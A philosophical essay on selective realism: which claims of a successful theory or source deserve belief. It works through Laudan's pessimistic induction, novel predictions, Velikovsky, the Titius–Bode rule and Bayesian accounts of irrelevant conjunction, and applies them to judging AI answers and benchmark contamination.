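# Selective realism and which claims of a successful source deserve belief

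## Successful theories that turned out to be false

Selective realism is the view in the philosophy of science that when a theory predicts correctly, its success gives people reason to believe only the claims that produced the prediction. Philosophers worked out this view between the late 1980s and the end of the 1990s, in response to the many theories that had predicted and explained very well but turned out to be false.

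False but successful theories are awkward for scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. The main support for realism is the no-miracles argument, which owes its name to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) pointed out that physicists predict observable events correctly by reasoning about electrons and curved space-time, and biologists do so by reasoning about DNA. This success has a natural explanation if these things exist, since the theories are then partly true accounts of how they behave. Otherwise, it would be a miracle that the calculations come out right. The relation between successive theories would also be puzzling. For example, physicists can recover Newton's law of gravitation as a limiting case of Einstein's theory, which makes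 sense if both men were describing the same thing and Einstein described it better.

People reason like this every day, from surprising facts to whatever would best explain them. Lyons's 2025 survey, *Scientific Realism*, borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen: someone hears scratching in the wall at midnight, finds that the cheese keeps disappearing, and concludes that there is a mouse. Van Fraassen, who is not a realist, explained the success of science differently. Scientists throw out the theories that fail, so the theories still in use are bound to be successful. Alan Musgrave replied in 1985 that this explains why scientists have successful theories but not why any particular theory works, especially when it correctly predicts something new. That reply seems right, so the no-miracles argument survives van Fraassen's objection, but the historical record is a harder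 problem for it.

### Laudan's list

Putnam had already considered what would follow if later scientists came to regard electrons as chemists now regard phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. Philosophers say that the word "phlogiston" does not refer, meaning that it names nothing that exists. If the same turned out to be true of every generation's theoretical terms, there would be an overwhelming inductive argument that, just as no such term from fifty years ago referred, none in use today does either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this worry to a French quarrel of the 1890s over the "bankruptcy of science", and quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré's description of a public that saw "ruins accumulated on ruins".

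Larry Laudan turned the worry into a case with evidence. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, had broad scope and had led to confirmed predictions. He then listed twelve theories that had been successful in this sense and whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, refer to nothing:

- the crystalline spheres that astronomers believed in until the end of the Middle Ages
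- the four humours of early medicine
- the effluvia that supposedly caused static electricity
- the geology of a universal flood
- the phlogiston theory
- the caloric theory of heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital forces in physiology
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
- circular inertia
- spontaneous generation

Laudan said he could give more examples and guessed, without giving a count, that for every successful theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

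Some of the twelve examples are weak. Hardly anyone would claim that the evidence for the four humours was as strong as the evidence for modern physiology. Caloric and the ether have stayed at the centre of the debate because their success is hard to deny.

Many chemists and physicists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and that a body grew warmer as caloric flowed into it. Lavoisier, Laplace and others used caloric to explain the conduction and radiation of heat and its role in chemical reactions, but physicists now hold that heat is not a substance.

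Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled as a wave through the luminiferous ether, a medium filling all of space, somewhat as sound travels through air. They used the ether to explain reflection, refraction, diffraction and polarization, until relativity theory did away with it.

The ether theory also made a surprising prediction that proved correct. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found it. Laudan could contrast such successes of false theories with the poor record of atomic theory in the same decades, even though its central term refers to something real.

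Realists can reply that the old theories were wrong in detail but approximately true. This reply depends on what "approximately true" means, and Laudan complained that hardly any realist had defined it. He considered one definition in the spirit of Karl Popper, on which a theory is approximately true when far more of its consequences are true than false. A theory could meet that condition even if every consequence tested so far was false, so approximate truth in this sense would not explain success. Some realists replied that scientists often use a concept fruitfully before anyone can analyse it. That is true, but realists use approximate truth to explain success, and if nobody can tell whether success follows from it, they have not yet given an explanation.

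Laudan compiled his list without fully defining approximate truth. He relied on a minimum condition that he thought any realist would accept, which is that a theory can be approximately true only if its central terms refer to something real. If nothing like a gene exists, for example, no theory of genes is approximately true, however well confirmed. Ether and caloric theories fail this condition. He also included theories whose terms did refer but which were still badly wrong. Between about 1920 and 1960, for example, geologists had a successful science of the earth's structure while believing that the continents never moved sideways.

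### Which premise to deny

The argument from such cases is called the pessimistic induction. Laudan concluded that a theory's success does not warrant believing that the theory is approximately true or that its central terms refer. He expressly denied having refuted realism in principle. Some readers take the argument as a forecast that present theories will also prove false, which is a stronger claim than his. Stated in terms of evidence, Laudan's argument is as follows.

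1. Many past theories were successful.
2. Those theories were not even approximately true.
3. Their success was of the same kind as the success of present theories.
4. If success supports a theory, it supports every claim in the theory.
5. Therefore the success of present theories is poor evidence for their claims about unobservable things.

The argument doesn't need present science to establish that the old theories were false, as Stanford (2003) showed in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*. Successful theories of the same subject have contradicted one another, so at most one of them is true and all the others were successful but false. A sceptic about present science can therefore avoid the strange position of relying on it, as premise 2 seems to require.

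Musgrave challenged premise 1. He wrote that few of the theories on the list, and arguably none, had predicted anything new, and that only this kind of success needs explaining. The bright spot already looks like an exception, and Lyons has since collected many more, including predictions from caloric theory, phlogiston theory and Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Requiring new predictions therefore shortens the list but still leaves some theories on it.

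Others have denied premise 2 by loosening the conditions for reference. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because the field plays the causal role that physicists once gave to the ether. Stanford replies that this defense abandons the point of realism, which was to justify trust in current scientific beliefs. If a word can refer even though scientists were wrong about nearly everything else concerning the thing it names, then "electron" may well refer too, but that gives us no reason to trust what physicists now believe about electrons.

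A third group denies premise 3 and argues that present science deserves more trust than past science. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that the amount of scientific work has doubled every fifteen to twenty years, so the discarded theories come from roughly the first 5 per cent of all the science ever done. He added that almost none of the best theories of the last fifty to eighty years have been abandoned. Brad Wray replied that someone in 1950, or in 1890, could have said the same about the theories of the preceding sixty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with neither, and holds that general relativity is safer than the crystalline spheres because of the particular evidence for general relativity. This is sensible, but it gives up on a general argument from success, so the realist has to examine theories one at a time.

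Peter Lewis questioned the inference rather than the premises. Suppose that every true theory succeeds, that one false theory in twenty also succeeds, and that only one theory in fifty is true. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are then true and successful, and 49 are false and successful. Success is a good test in this example because it rules out 95 per cent of the false theories, yet most successful theories are still false. A long list of successful but false theories therefore doesn't show that success is unrelated to truth. But this is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular theory, because a successful theory in this example has only a 29 per cent chance of being true. To justify more confidence, the realist must argue that true theories are more common now than they used to be, which returns to the dispute over premise 3.

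Lyons argues from individual cases rather than statistics. If, as realists say, a striking success from a false theory would be a miracle, then a single clear case is a counterexample. This argument is effective against a realist who claims that success always comes with truth, but much weaker against one who claims only that it usually does.

### Crediting the parts

Selective realists deny premise 4. *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (Vickers 2016) illustrates their reasoning with a medical example (PMI stands for "pessimistic meta-induction", another name for the same argument). A doctor believes that a patient has the adenovirus and, reasoning from this, correctly predicts how the symptoms will develop. In fact the patient has a different cold virus. Nobody would call the correct prediction a miracle or take it as proof of adenovirus. The reasoning needed only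 the assumption that the patient had a cold virus, which was true.

Philip Kitcher gave the idea its modern form in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). He separated a theory's working posits, the claims that scientists actually used to achieve its success, from background posits that merely seemed to be required. He put the existence of the ether in the second group. Stathis Psillos, in a 1999 book, called the same move *divide et impera*, "divide and rule". Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, quotes his aim of crediting the constituents that "really fuel the derivation" of a prediction. On this view, the no-miracles argument covers only the claims responsible for a successful prediction. It would be a miracle if those claims were not at least approximately true, but scientists could have dropped an idle posit without losing the prediction, so its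 falsehood needs no explanation.

John Worrall had proposed a different division in 1989, which he called structural realism. He suggested believing a successful theory's equations and suspending judgement on what sort of thing they describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he took both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction seriously and wanted "the best of both worlds". When physicists gave up the ether, they kept Fresnel's equations, which on this view were the part of the theory that deserved belief.

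Selective realism makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a theory's success supports its working posits, meaning those the success depended on, and not its idle ones. The second is that the working posits of old theories have survived, at least approximately, in their successors. If historians found a false posit that a great success had plainly depended on, both claims would be in doubt. It is also not obvious which posits a success depended on. Kitcher and Psillos disagreed about whether the ether was one of them. Psillos thought that the ether, as the carrier of light waves, had played a crucial part in the wave theory's successes, and he tried to save it by arguing that the word "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field.

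Selective realism also requires realists to give up some of what they had believed, as Laudan warned before anyone had worked the position out. Realists of his day held that evidence for a theory supports everything in it, including its deepest claims about what the world is made of. If success supports only some parts of a theory, those deepest claims may be untested, and a very successful theory may contain important claims that are plainly false. Realists also lose their reason for demanding that a new theory keep the entities of the successful theory it replaces. A selective realist cannot simply believe a well-tested textbook. Someone has to check the derivation of each success to see which claims it used, and any claim it did not use needs support from elsewhere.

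The same choice arises with an AI system. Suppose a chemist asks a language model for the melting point of a new compound. The model gives a figure, a page of reasoning, and several background claims about, for example, the compound's crystal structure and how related compounds behave. The chemist measures the melting point and the figure is right. Someone who treats the page as the older realists treated theories will believe all of it. Someone impressed by the caloric and ether cases will believe only the figure, which the measurement has already confirmed. A selective realist will ask which of the steps and background claims the figure depended on. This is harder to check for a language model than for Fresnel's theory, which had a published derivation, because the reasoning the model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

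## Which successes count as evidence

A selective realist has to decide whether a success is good enough to support any of a theory's claims before asking which of them produced it. Most realists since the 1980s have required a novel prediction, meaning a correct prediction of something that was not used to build the theory.

Laudan counted a theory's explanations of known facts among its successes, but such successes are easy to achieve. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the phlogiston theory proposed that the phlogiston these substances lost had negative weight. Because they had adjusted the theory to fit the facts, it would have fitted them whether or not phlogiston existed, so its success would be no miracle if the theory were false.

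Realists were free to raise the standard in this way. In *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, Vickers (2016) points out that they never had to claim that most of present science is true, so they can accept that fewer theories qualify for belief.

### New in time or new in use

"Novel" has two main senses, which Lyons calls temporal novelty and use-novelty. A prediction is temporally novel if scientists did not know the fact when they derived it. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted how far the sun would bend passing starlight, and astronomers first measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. A prediction is use-novel if the theorist did not use the fact in building the theory, even if everyone knew it. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gave the right shift,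 although he had not used the shift to build the theory.

Temporal novelty makes evidence depend oddly on dates. If an astronomer had measured the bending of starlight in 1910, the same measurement would have counted for less. Use-novelty avoids this but makes evidence depend on what the theorist had in mind. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether the theory is true.

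John Worrall proposed asking instead whether anyone needed the fact to build the theory. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. They cannot then also cite those bands as independent support for the theory. No one had to fit the theory to the bright spot in the shadow of a disc, because the spot followed from the idea that light is a wave. On Worrall's view, the spot would have supported the theory just as well if Fresnel had known about it all along.

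The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that helps explain why novelty matters. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2^99, so the second person almost certainly has some method.

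Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the coin alternates between tails and heads for 99 tosses. Both people now seem equally believable about the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern in the results. So writing the list before the tosses doesn't matter in itself, but it matters in Maher's version because it rules out copying.

In Deborah Mayo's account, a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A claim can sometimes pass such a test on the same data used to build it. For example, a teacher who calculates a class's average mark bases the claim about the average entirely on the students' marks, and those marks establish it beyond doubt. Novelty is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb for excluding luck and adjustment, because it rules out some good evidence and lets in some bad evidence.

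### Velikovsky's hot planet

In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Immanuel Velikovsky drew on myths and ancient manuscripts to argue that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet. He wrote that Venus almost hit the earth a few thousand years ago and settled into its present orbit only after nearly colliding with Mars. He argued that these upheavals and its passes close to the sun had heated Venus, so it "must still be hot". Most scientists at the time expected a cold surface, because the planet's clouds reflect so much sunlight. The surface is in fact about 460°C, so Velikovsky was right that Venus is hot.

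This was a novel prediction in both senses, and the claims behind it were wildly false. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013), argues that a realist can still dismiss it, because "hot" is so vague. Any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as a success. A prediction doesn't need a number to earn credit. Fresnel's theory gained great credit from a bright spot in the middle of a shadow, because hardly anyone would have expected one without the wave theory. But a planet closer to the sun than the earth might well be hot for all sorts of reasons.

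How much credit Velikovsky deserves depends on how strongly Venus's clouds suggested a cold surface. Vickers treats the odds of a hot or cold surface as close to even and, using illustrative figures, calculates that confidence in Velikovsky's claims should rise from 20 to 31 per cent. Someone who thought the clouds made a cold surface very likely would have to give him more credit, but should also have started far below 20 per cent, given the rest of the story. Velikovsky had predicted for the same reasons that Mars would be hot, and astronomers already knew that it was not. Failures like this count against a theory, so its best prediction is not enough to judge it by.

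### The Titius–Bode rule

The Titius–Bode rule is a harder case because it gives exact figures. Johann Titius published it in 1766, and Johann Bode took it up a few years later. It gives a planet's average distance from the sun as

r = 4 + 3 × 2^n

in units that make the earth's distance 10. For Mercury, n is minus infinity, so the second term is zero. Then n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. The place for n = 3 was empty, because astronomers knew of nothing between Mars and Jupiter.

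| Body | n | Distance by the rule | Measured distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 4 | 3.9 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 7 | 7.2 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mars | 2 | 16 | 15.2 | +5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 28 | 27.7 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Saturn | 5 | 100 | 95.8 | +4% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 196 | 192 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 388 | 300 | +29% |

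The distances of the six planets from Mercury to Saturn are weak evidence for the rule, since Titius chose it to fit them. Uranus is stronger evidence because William Herschel discovered it fifteen years after Titius published the rule. The rule gives a distance of 4 + 3 × 64 = 196, and the actual distance was 192. This success encouraged astronomers to search the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where the asteroid Ceres was found at almost exactly the distance the rule gives.

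A rough calculation shows how lucky a guess about Uranus would have had to be. Each known planet was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the sun as the one before it, so the next planet after Saturn could reasonably have been anywhere from 130 to 330 units from the sun. A blind guess in that range would come within 4 units of the true distance about one time in 25. The rule's success with Uranus is therefore much more impressive than Velikovsky's prediction. Together with Ceres, it gave an astronomer in 1801 good reason to take the rule seriously.

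The rule then failed for Neptune, giving 4 + 3 × 128 = 388, which is 29 per cent too far. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier had used the rule as a starting guess when they calculated where to look for Neptune. Both put the planet much too far from the sun, although they got its direction in the sky almost right. For the next position the rule gives 772, nearly twice the distance of Pluto. According to Lyons, scientists now regard the rule's success as partly a coincidence.

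Astronomers in the 1760s already knew the relative distances of the planets to much better than 1 per cent, so the rule's errors of 3 to 5 per cent for Mercury, Venus and Mars showed that it was at best approximate. The rule also proposed no cause for the spacing, so it made no claim about anything unobservable that its success could support. A realist could have expected a planet near 196 without believing that the rule was a law of nature.

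### Degrees of success

Vickers concludes from Velikovsky's case that predictions can be more or less impressive, depending on how likely they were to come true by luck and how closely they match the measurements. Both matter, because a prediction to eight decimal places is not very impressive if measurement confirms only the first. The Uranus prediction does fairly well on both criteria, with a roughly one in 25 chance of coming true by luck and an error of 2 per cent. Velikovsky's prediction does badly on the first and can't be judged on the second because it gives no figure.

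These scales apply to single predictions. In *Theory Change and Degrees of Success*, Fahrbach (2011) grades a theory's whole record by the number, variety and quality of the tests it has passed. Even very weak tests can add up. Chemists have made millions of new substances, and each was a test that the periodic table had a small chance of failing. The quality of data has improved too. An ambitious sky survey completed in 1908 recorded the brightness and position of 45,000 stars, while the Sloan Digital Sky Survey covered hundreds of millions of stars, galaxies and quasars. Fahrbach argues that the false theories on Laudan's list had only modest success by comparison, and that only a very high degree of success justifies belief.

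Fahrbach's argument is a reasonable defence of the periodic table, but it has gaps. Growth in data and computing power shows that scientists had more opportunities to test their theories, but we still have to check how severely they tested any particular theory. Fahrbach also sets fundamental physics aside as a special case, although some of the most important theory changes of the twentieth century happened there. And for a selective realist, testing one claim many times doesn't support the theory's other claims.

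If success comes in degrees, realists face the threshold problem of how much is enough. Kyle Stanford argued in 2009 that they have no principled way to set a level of success above which a theory must be true. Vickers replies that confidence also comes in degrees. A realist can have little confidence in Velikovsky's claims, moderate confidence in some other theory's and very high confidence in a few, without drawing a line anywhere. On this account, being a realist means holding that at least some successes justify high confidence in the claims that produced them.

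Vickers is right that realists don't need to draw an exact line. Doctors can't say at what temperature a fever begins, but they know that 40°C is a fever. However, his reply makes realism much weaker than Putnam's version, since someone could accept it while doubting most of present science. Vickers admits that nobody has worked out how much confidence a given degree of success justifies. Some false theories have also made predictions far too accurate to be luck, so a realist with a perfect measure of success still wouldn't know which of a theory's claims to believe.

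### Guesses, leaked questions and new problems

Luck and adjustment can also explain a correct answer from an AI system. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and more often if it can rule out an option. Like Velikovsky's prediction, a single right answer of this kind adds very little credibility to the reasoning that came with it.

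Memorization is a more serious problem. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and these questions often end up in the text that models learn from. Researchers call this contamination. A correct answer to a leaked question is weak evidence of a model's ability, just as a theory's fit with the facts used to build it is weak evidence for the theory.

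*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct test for leaks. The researchers gave four language models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with their official answers, though neither was in its input. Across many such runs it reproduced 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 96 per cent of a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them.

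When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17 per cent. With 80 per cent of the questions disqualified, the highest possible score was about 20 per cent. The model had answered roughly 86 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, though some of those may also have leaked undetected. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do school maths. Its answers to the leaked questions are poor evidence of its ability either way.

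In another experiment, success came entirely from memory. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Scores jumped once there were about 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores dropped to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the benchmark. These models were too small to do much mathematics, but a large model that has seen a test might remember some answers and work out others.

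Even a correct answer to a question the model has never seen can be weak evidence of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has seen three problems of a certain type and one that has seen 10,000. The first may need real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Mario Alai had similarly required novel facts to differ in kind from the facts used to build a scientific theory.

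A long answer is harder to guess, but a model may still have memorised it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that heavily contaminated models reproduced long solutions about as well as short ones when the models always picked the likeliest next word. Adding randomness to the choice of words reduced accuracy more on long solutions. In the largest model, it fell by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and by about 100 per cent on solutions of 400.

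The best evidence therefore comes from an unfamiliar kind of problem, written after the model's training ended, with a long and exact answer. If the answer is a twelve-digit number, a blind guess has one chance in 900 billion of being right. The chemist's melting point is much weaker evidence. The compound is new, but the model's training data probably described similar ones. If those compounds narrow the plausible range to 20 degrees, a guess within that range will come within one degree of the right figure about one time in ten.

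## How a correct result supports some claims and not others

Scientists almost never derive a prediction from a single claim, so even a very accurate prediction doesn't show which claims it supports. To predict where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs a law of gravitation, the masses and positions of the other planets, and an account of how a telescope bends light. The French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

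Duhem was thinking mainly of predictions that fail. In the nineteenth century Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water, but Foucault found the opposite. Duhem argued that the experiment showed that at least one of a large group of assumptions was wrong, but not which one. Astronomers met the same difficulty with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's theory, looked for an unknown planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for a planet they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

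The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, and wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Philosophers call this view holism. If a failed test counts only against a group of claims together, a successful test may seem to support the whole group. That would give Laudan the fourth premise of his argument, that success supports every claim in a theory.

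A correct prediction can support some of the claims behind it more than others. Suppose a prediction depends on a new hypothesis with a 30 per cent chance of being true and an unrelated assumption about the telescope with a 90 per cent chance. The predicted result has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if both are true and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. If it occurs, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 78 per cent and that of the telescope assumption to 97 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 8 per cent and that of the telescope assumption only to 87 per cent. The hypothesis is affected more in both cases because it was less certain to begin with.

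This calculation treats the two claims as independent. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, object that a hypothesis and the theory of the instrument that tests it often belong to the same larger theory, so they tend to be true or false together. In their model, this link tends to make a positive result support an improbable hypothesis more and a probable one less. How the support is divided therefore depends on how the claims are related, but holism doesn't require equal shares, or any share for a claim that the prediction didn't need.

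### Irrelevant conjunction

Hypothetico-deductivism, the simplest account of evidence, gives credit to claims that a prediction didn't need. It holds that a correct prediction supports any hypothesis that implies it when combined with background knowledge. The wave theory of light implies a bright spot in the shadow of a disc. But the claim "the wave theory is true and whales are fish" implies the same spot, so on this account the spot supports that claim too. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, and in 1980 Clark Glymour argued that it made hypothetico-deductivism hopeless.

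The problem gets worse if we add a principle Carl Hempel once proposed, that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever follows from it. "Whales are fish" follows from the combined claim, so the bright spot would be evidence that whales are fish. Together, the two rules imply that any observation supports any claim. Laudan's fourth premise is Hempel's principle applied to whole theories, so selective realists have good reason to be wary of that premise.

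Many philosophers now measure support by changes in probability. On this Bayesian approach, evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable. For example, suppose two unrelated claims, A and B, have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. A result E has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false, whether or not B is true.

In 1,000 cases with these proportions, A is true in 300, and E occurs in 270 of those. A is false in the other 700, and E occurs in 70 of those. So E occurs in 340 cases, and A is true in 270 of them, or 79 per cent. B is true in a fifth of the cases in each of these groups, so it is true in 68 of the 340, which is still 20 per cent. Both claims are true in 54 of the 340, or 16 per cent, compared with 60 of the original 1,000, or 6 per cent.

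| Claim | Probability before E | Probability after E | Difference | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.79 | +0.49 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.06 | 0.16 | +0.10 | 2.6 |
| A and not B | 0.24 | 0.64 | +0.40 | 2.6 |

E makes "A and B" more probable only because it makes A more probable. It raises the probability of "A and not B" by the same factor, so it gives no reason to prefer B to not B.

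Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose that evidence supports a hypothesis H, and that adding a claim X to H makes no difference to how probable the evidence is. Then

gain for "H and X" = (probability of X if H is true) × (gain for H)

In the example, 0.2 × 0.49 gives the gain of 0.10 in the table. The combined claim gains less than H alone unless H makes X certain.

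This holds if we measure support by the difference between the two probabilities or by the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. That ratio is 9 for A and about 3 for "A and B". It doesn't hold if we divide the later probability by the earlier one, since both claims then score 2.6. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objected that solutions of this kind depend on the choice of measure and only soften the conflict with the intuition that the combined claim should gain nothing.

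Neither objection weakens selective realism much. A selective realist wants to know whether to believe B, and the result leaves B's probability at 0.2 on any measure. The combined claim looks like a problem only to someone who insists on accepting or rejecting a theory as a whole.

### What counts as part of a theory

To credit the parts of a theory separately, we need to know what its parts are, and logic alone allows some strange divisions. For example, A is equivalent to the claims "A or E" and "A or not E" taken together. When E occurs, the first claim becomes certain, but the probability of the second falls from 0.93 to 0.79. In 1983 Karl Popper and David Miller used a division like this to argue that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. The natural reply is that "A or not E" isn't really a part of A.

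Gemes (2005), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, defines the "content parts" of a hypothesis in a way that excludes some of its consequences. For example, "this swan is white" is a content part of the hypothesis that all swans are white. "This swan is white or that pond is frozen" also follows from the hypothesis, but is not a content part. To apply the definition, we list the ways the smaller statement could be true, counting only the facts it mentions. We then check whether, in each case, the remaining facts could be filled in so that the hypothesis is true too. The statement about the pond fails this test because it would be true if the swan were black and the pond frozen, and in that case not all swans could be white.

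Gemes next writes a theory as a list of axioms. Each is a content part of the theory, and none repeats anything that follows from the others. A correct prediction supports an axiom only if no such list allows the prediction to be derived without that axiom. Under this rule, the bright spot supports the wave theory but not the claim about whales. The rule also makes Hempel's principle much safer. A white swan supports "all swans are white", and through it the claim that the next swan will be white, but it doesn't support a claim about whales even if someone adds one to the theory.

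Gemes admits that this doesn't cover every kind of evidence. It applies only when the evidence follows deductively from the theory, so it excludes statistical hypotheses, which only make their evidence probable. It also excludes a detective's inference that Smith murdered Jones, based on the facts that Smith owned the gun, left the only fingerprints on it and had a motive. The murder explains these facts, but they don't follow deductively from it.

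A critic named Park raised a different difficulty, using a theory with two axioms, that all dogs are mammals and that if Lassie is a mammal, it is raining in Seoul. Since Lassie is a dog, the theory predicts rain in Seoul, and the prediction depends on both axioms. Rain in Seoul therefore supports the claim that all dogs are mammals. Gemes accepts this result, blames its oddity on the silly second axiom, and adds that the support exists only relative to the theory. That reply is fair, but it means a selective realist must show more than that a prediction depends on a claim. Anyone can make a claim necessary by inventing a link between it and the prediction, so the support must also depend on how credible the link is.

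A single claim can also contain irrelevant content. In an example that Vickers discusses, someone predicts that a crowded lift won't move because its load is 50 kg too heavy. The lift doesn't move, but the prediction needed only the weaker claim that the load was too heavy. As with B in the earlier example, the result gives us no new reason to believe the figure of 50 kg rather than 30 kg or 80 kg. A rule for finding these weaker claims needs a restriction like Gemes's, because every claim entails "this claim or some other".

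The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has applied the idea of content parts to probabilities. In his view, evidence genuinely supports the whole of a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every content part that goes beyond the evidence. "A and B" fails this requirement because E does not raise the probability of B. A theory with one untested part can therefore keep succeeding without ever becoming probable as a whole. After two independent results like E, the probability of A is 0.97, and after three it is 0.997. The probability of "A and B" rises to 0.194 and then to 0.199, but it can never exceed 0.2, the probability of B.

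### Credit by track record

B gained nothing in these examples because it had no connection with A. A claim that played no part in a prediction can still gain from its success if it is connected with a claim that did. Suppose that a coin is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads nine times in ten. Before the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 70 per cent. If the first toss lands heads, the coin is more likely to be weighted, and that chance rises to 76 per cent. Predicting the first toss didn't require any claim about the second. Hawthorne and Fitelson use a similar pair of tosses to show that a claim can add nothing to a prediction and still be related to the hypothesis behind it.

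The same reasoning gives the best case for believing everything a successful source asserts, whether the source is a person, an instrument or a computer program. Suppose a source has a 0.5 probability of being reliable. It answers a question that we can check and makes a claim that we can't. The answer will be right with probability 0.9 if the source is reliable and 0.3 if it is not. The claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is reliable and 0.5 if it is not.

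The answer is right. A reliable source was three times as likely as an unreliable one to get it right, so the probability that the source is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This raises the probability of the unchecked claim from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, even though the answer did not depend on that claim.

| Checked answers | Probability that the source is reliable | Probability of the unchecked claim |
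|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One right | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two right | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Three right | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One wrong | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The unchecked claim gains support because correct results show that its source is reliable. This is credit by track record. In the earlier example, A gained support because a correct result depended on it, which is credit by dependence. Credit by track record applies much more widely, to anything the source asserts, but it has a lower maximum. However many answers turn out to be right, the unchecked claim's probability can't rise above 0.9, because even a reliable source is wrong one time in ten, whereas A's reached 0.997 after three successes.

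Scientists rely on track records whenever they calibrate an instrument. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of an archaeologist who doubts a technique for dating objects and tries it on objects with dates chiselled into them. If it gets those dates right, the archaeologist can place more trust in the date it gives for an unmarked object that played no part in the tests.

Their model shows how much this can help. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and a finding has a probability of 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false. An instrument reports the finding, but it is as likely to be giving random yes-or-no readings as to be perfectly reliable. The report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.625. If the instrument has also passed two checks against known facts, the report raises it to 0.70.

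Calibration works because someone knows the right answers. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn 2020) contrasts it with judging a source by whether it agrees with what we already believe. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, someone who is 90 per cent confident of a claim and hears it from an unknown source should raise the probability that the source is reliable from 50 to 64 per cent. Someone who is only 10 per cent confident should lower it from 50 to 17 per cent. Neither person has checked the claim, so if it is false, the first trusts the source more because they share its mistake. Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither this model nor its main rival solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from its own unchecked statements.

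Agreement between two doubtful instruments is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bovens and Hartmann show that it can even reduce confidence in a hypothesis, if the instruments agree on something improbable and the one used for comparison is probably unreliable. In that case the agreement suggests that both instruments are giving positive readings at random.

### When reliability carries over

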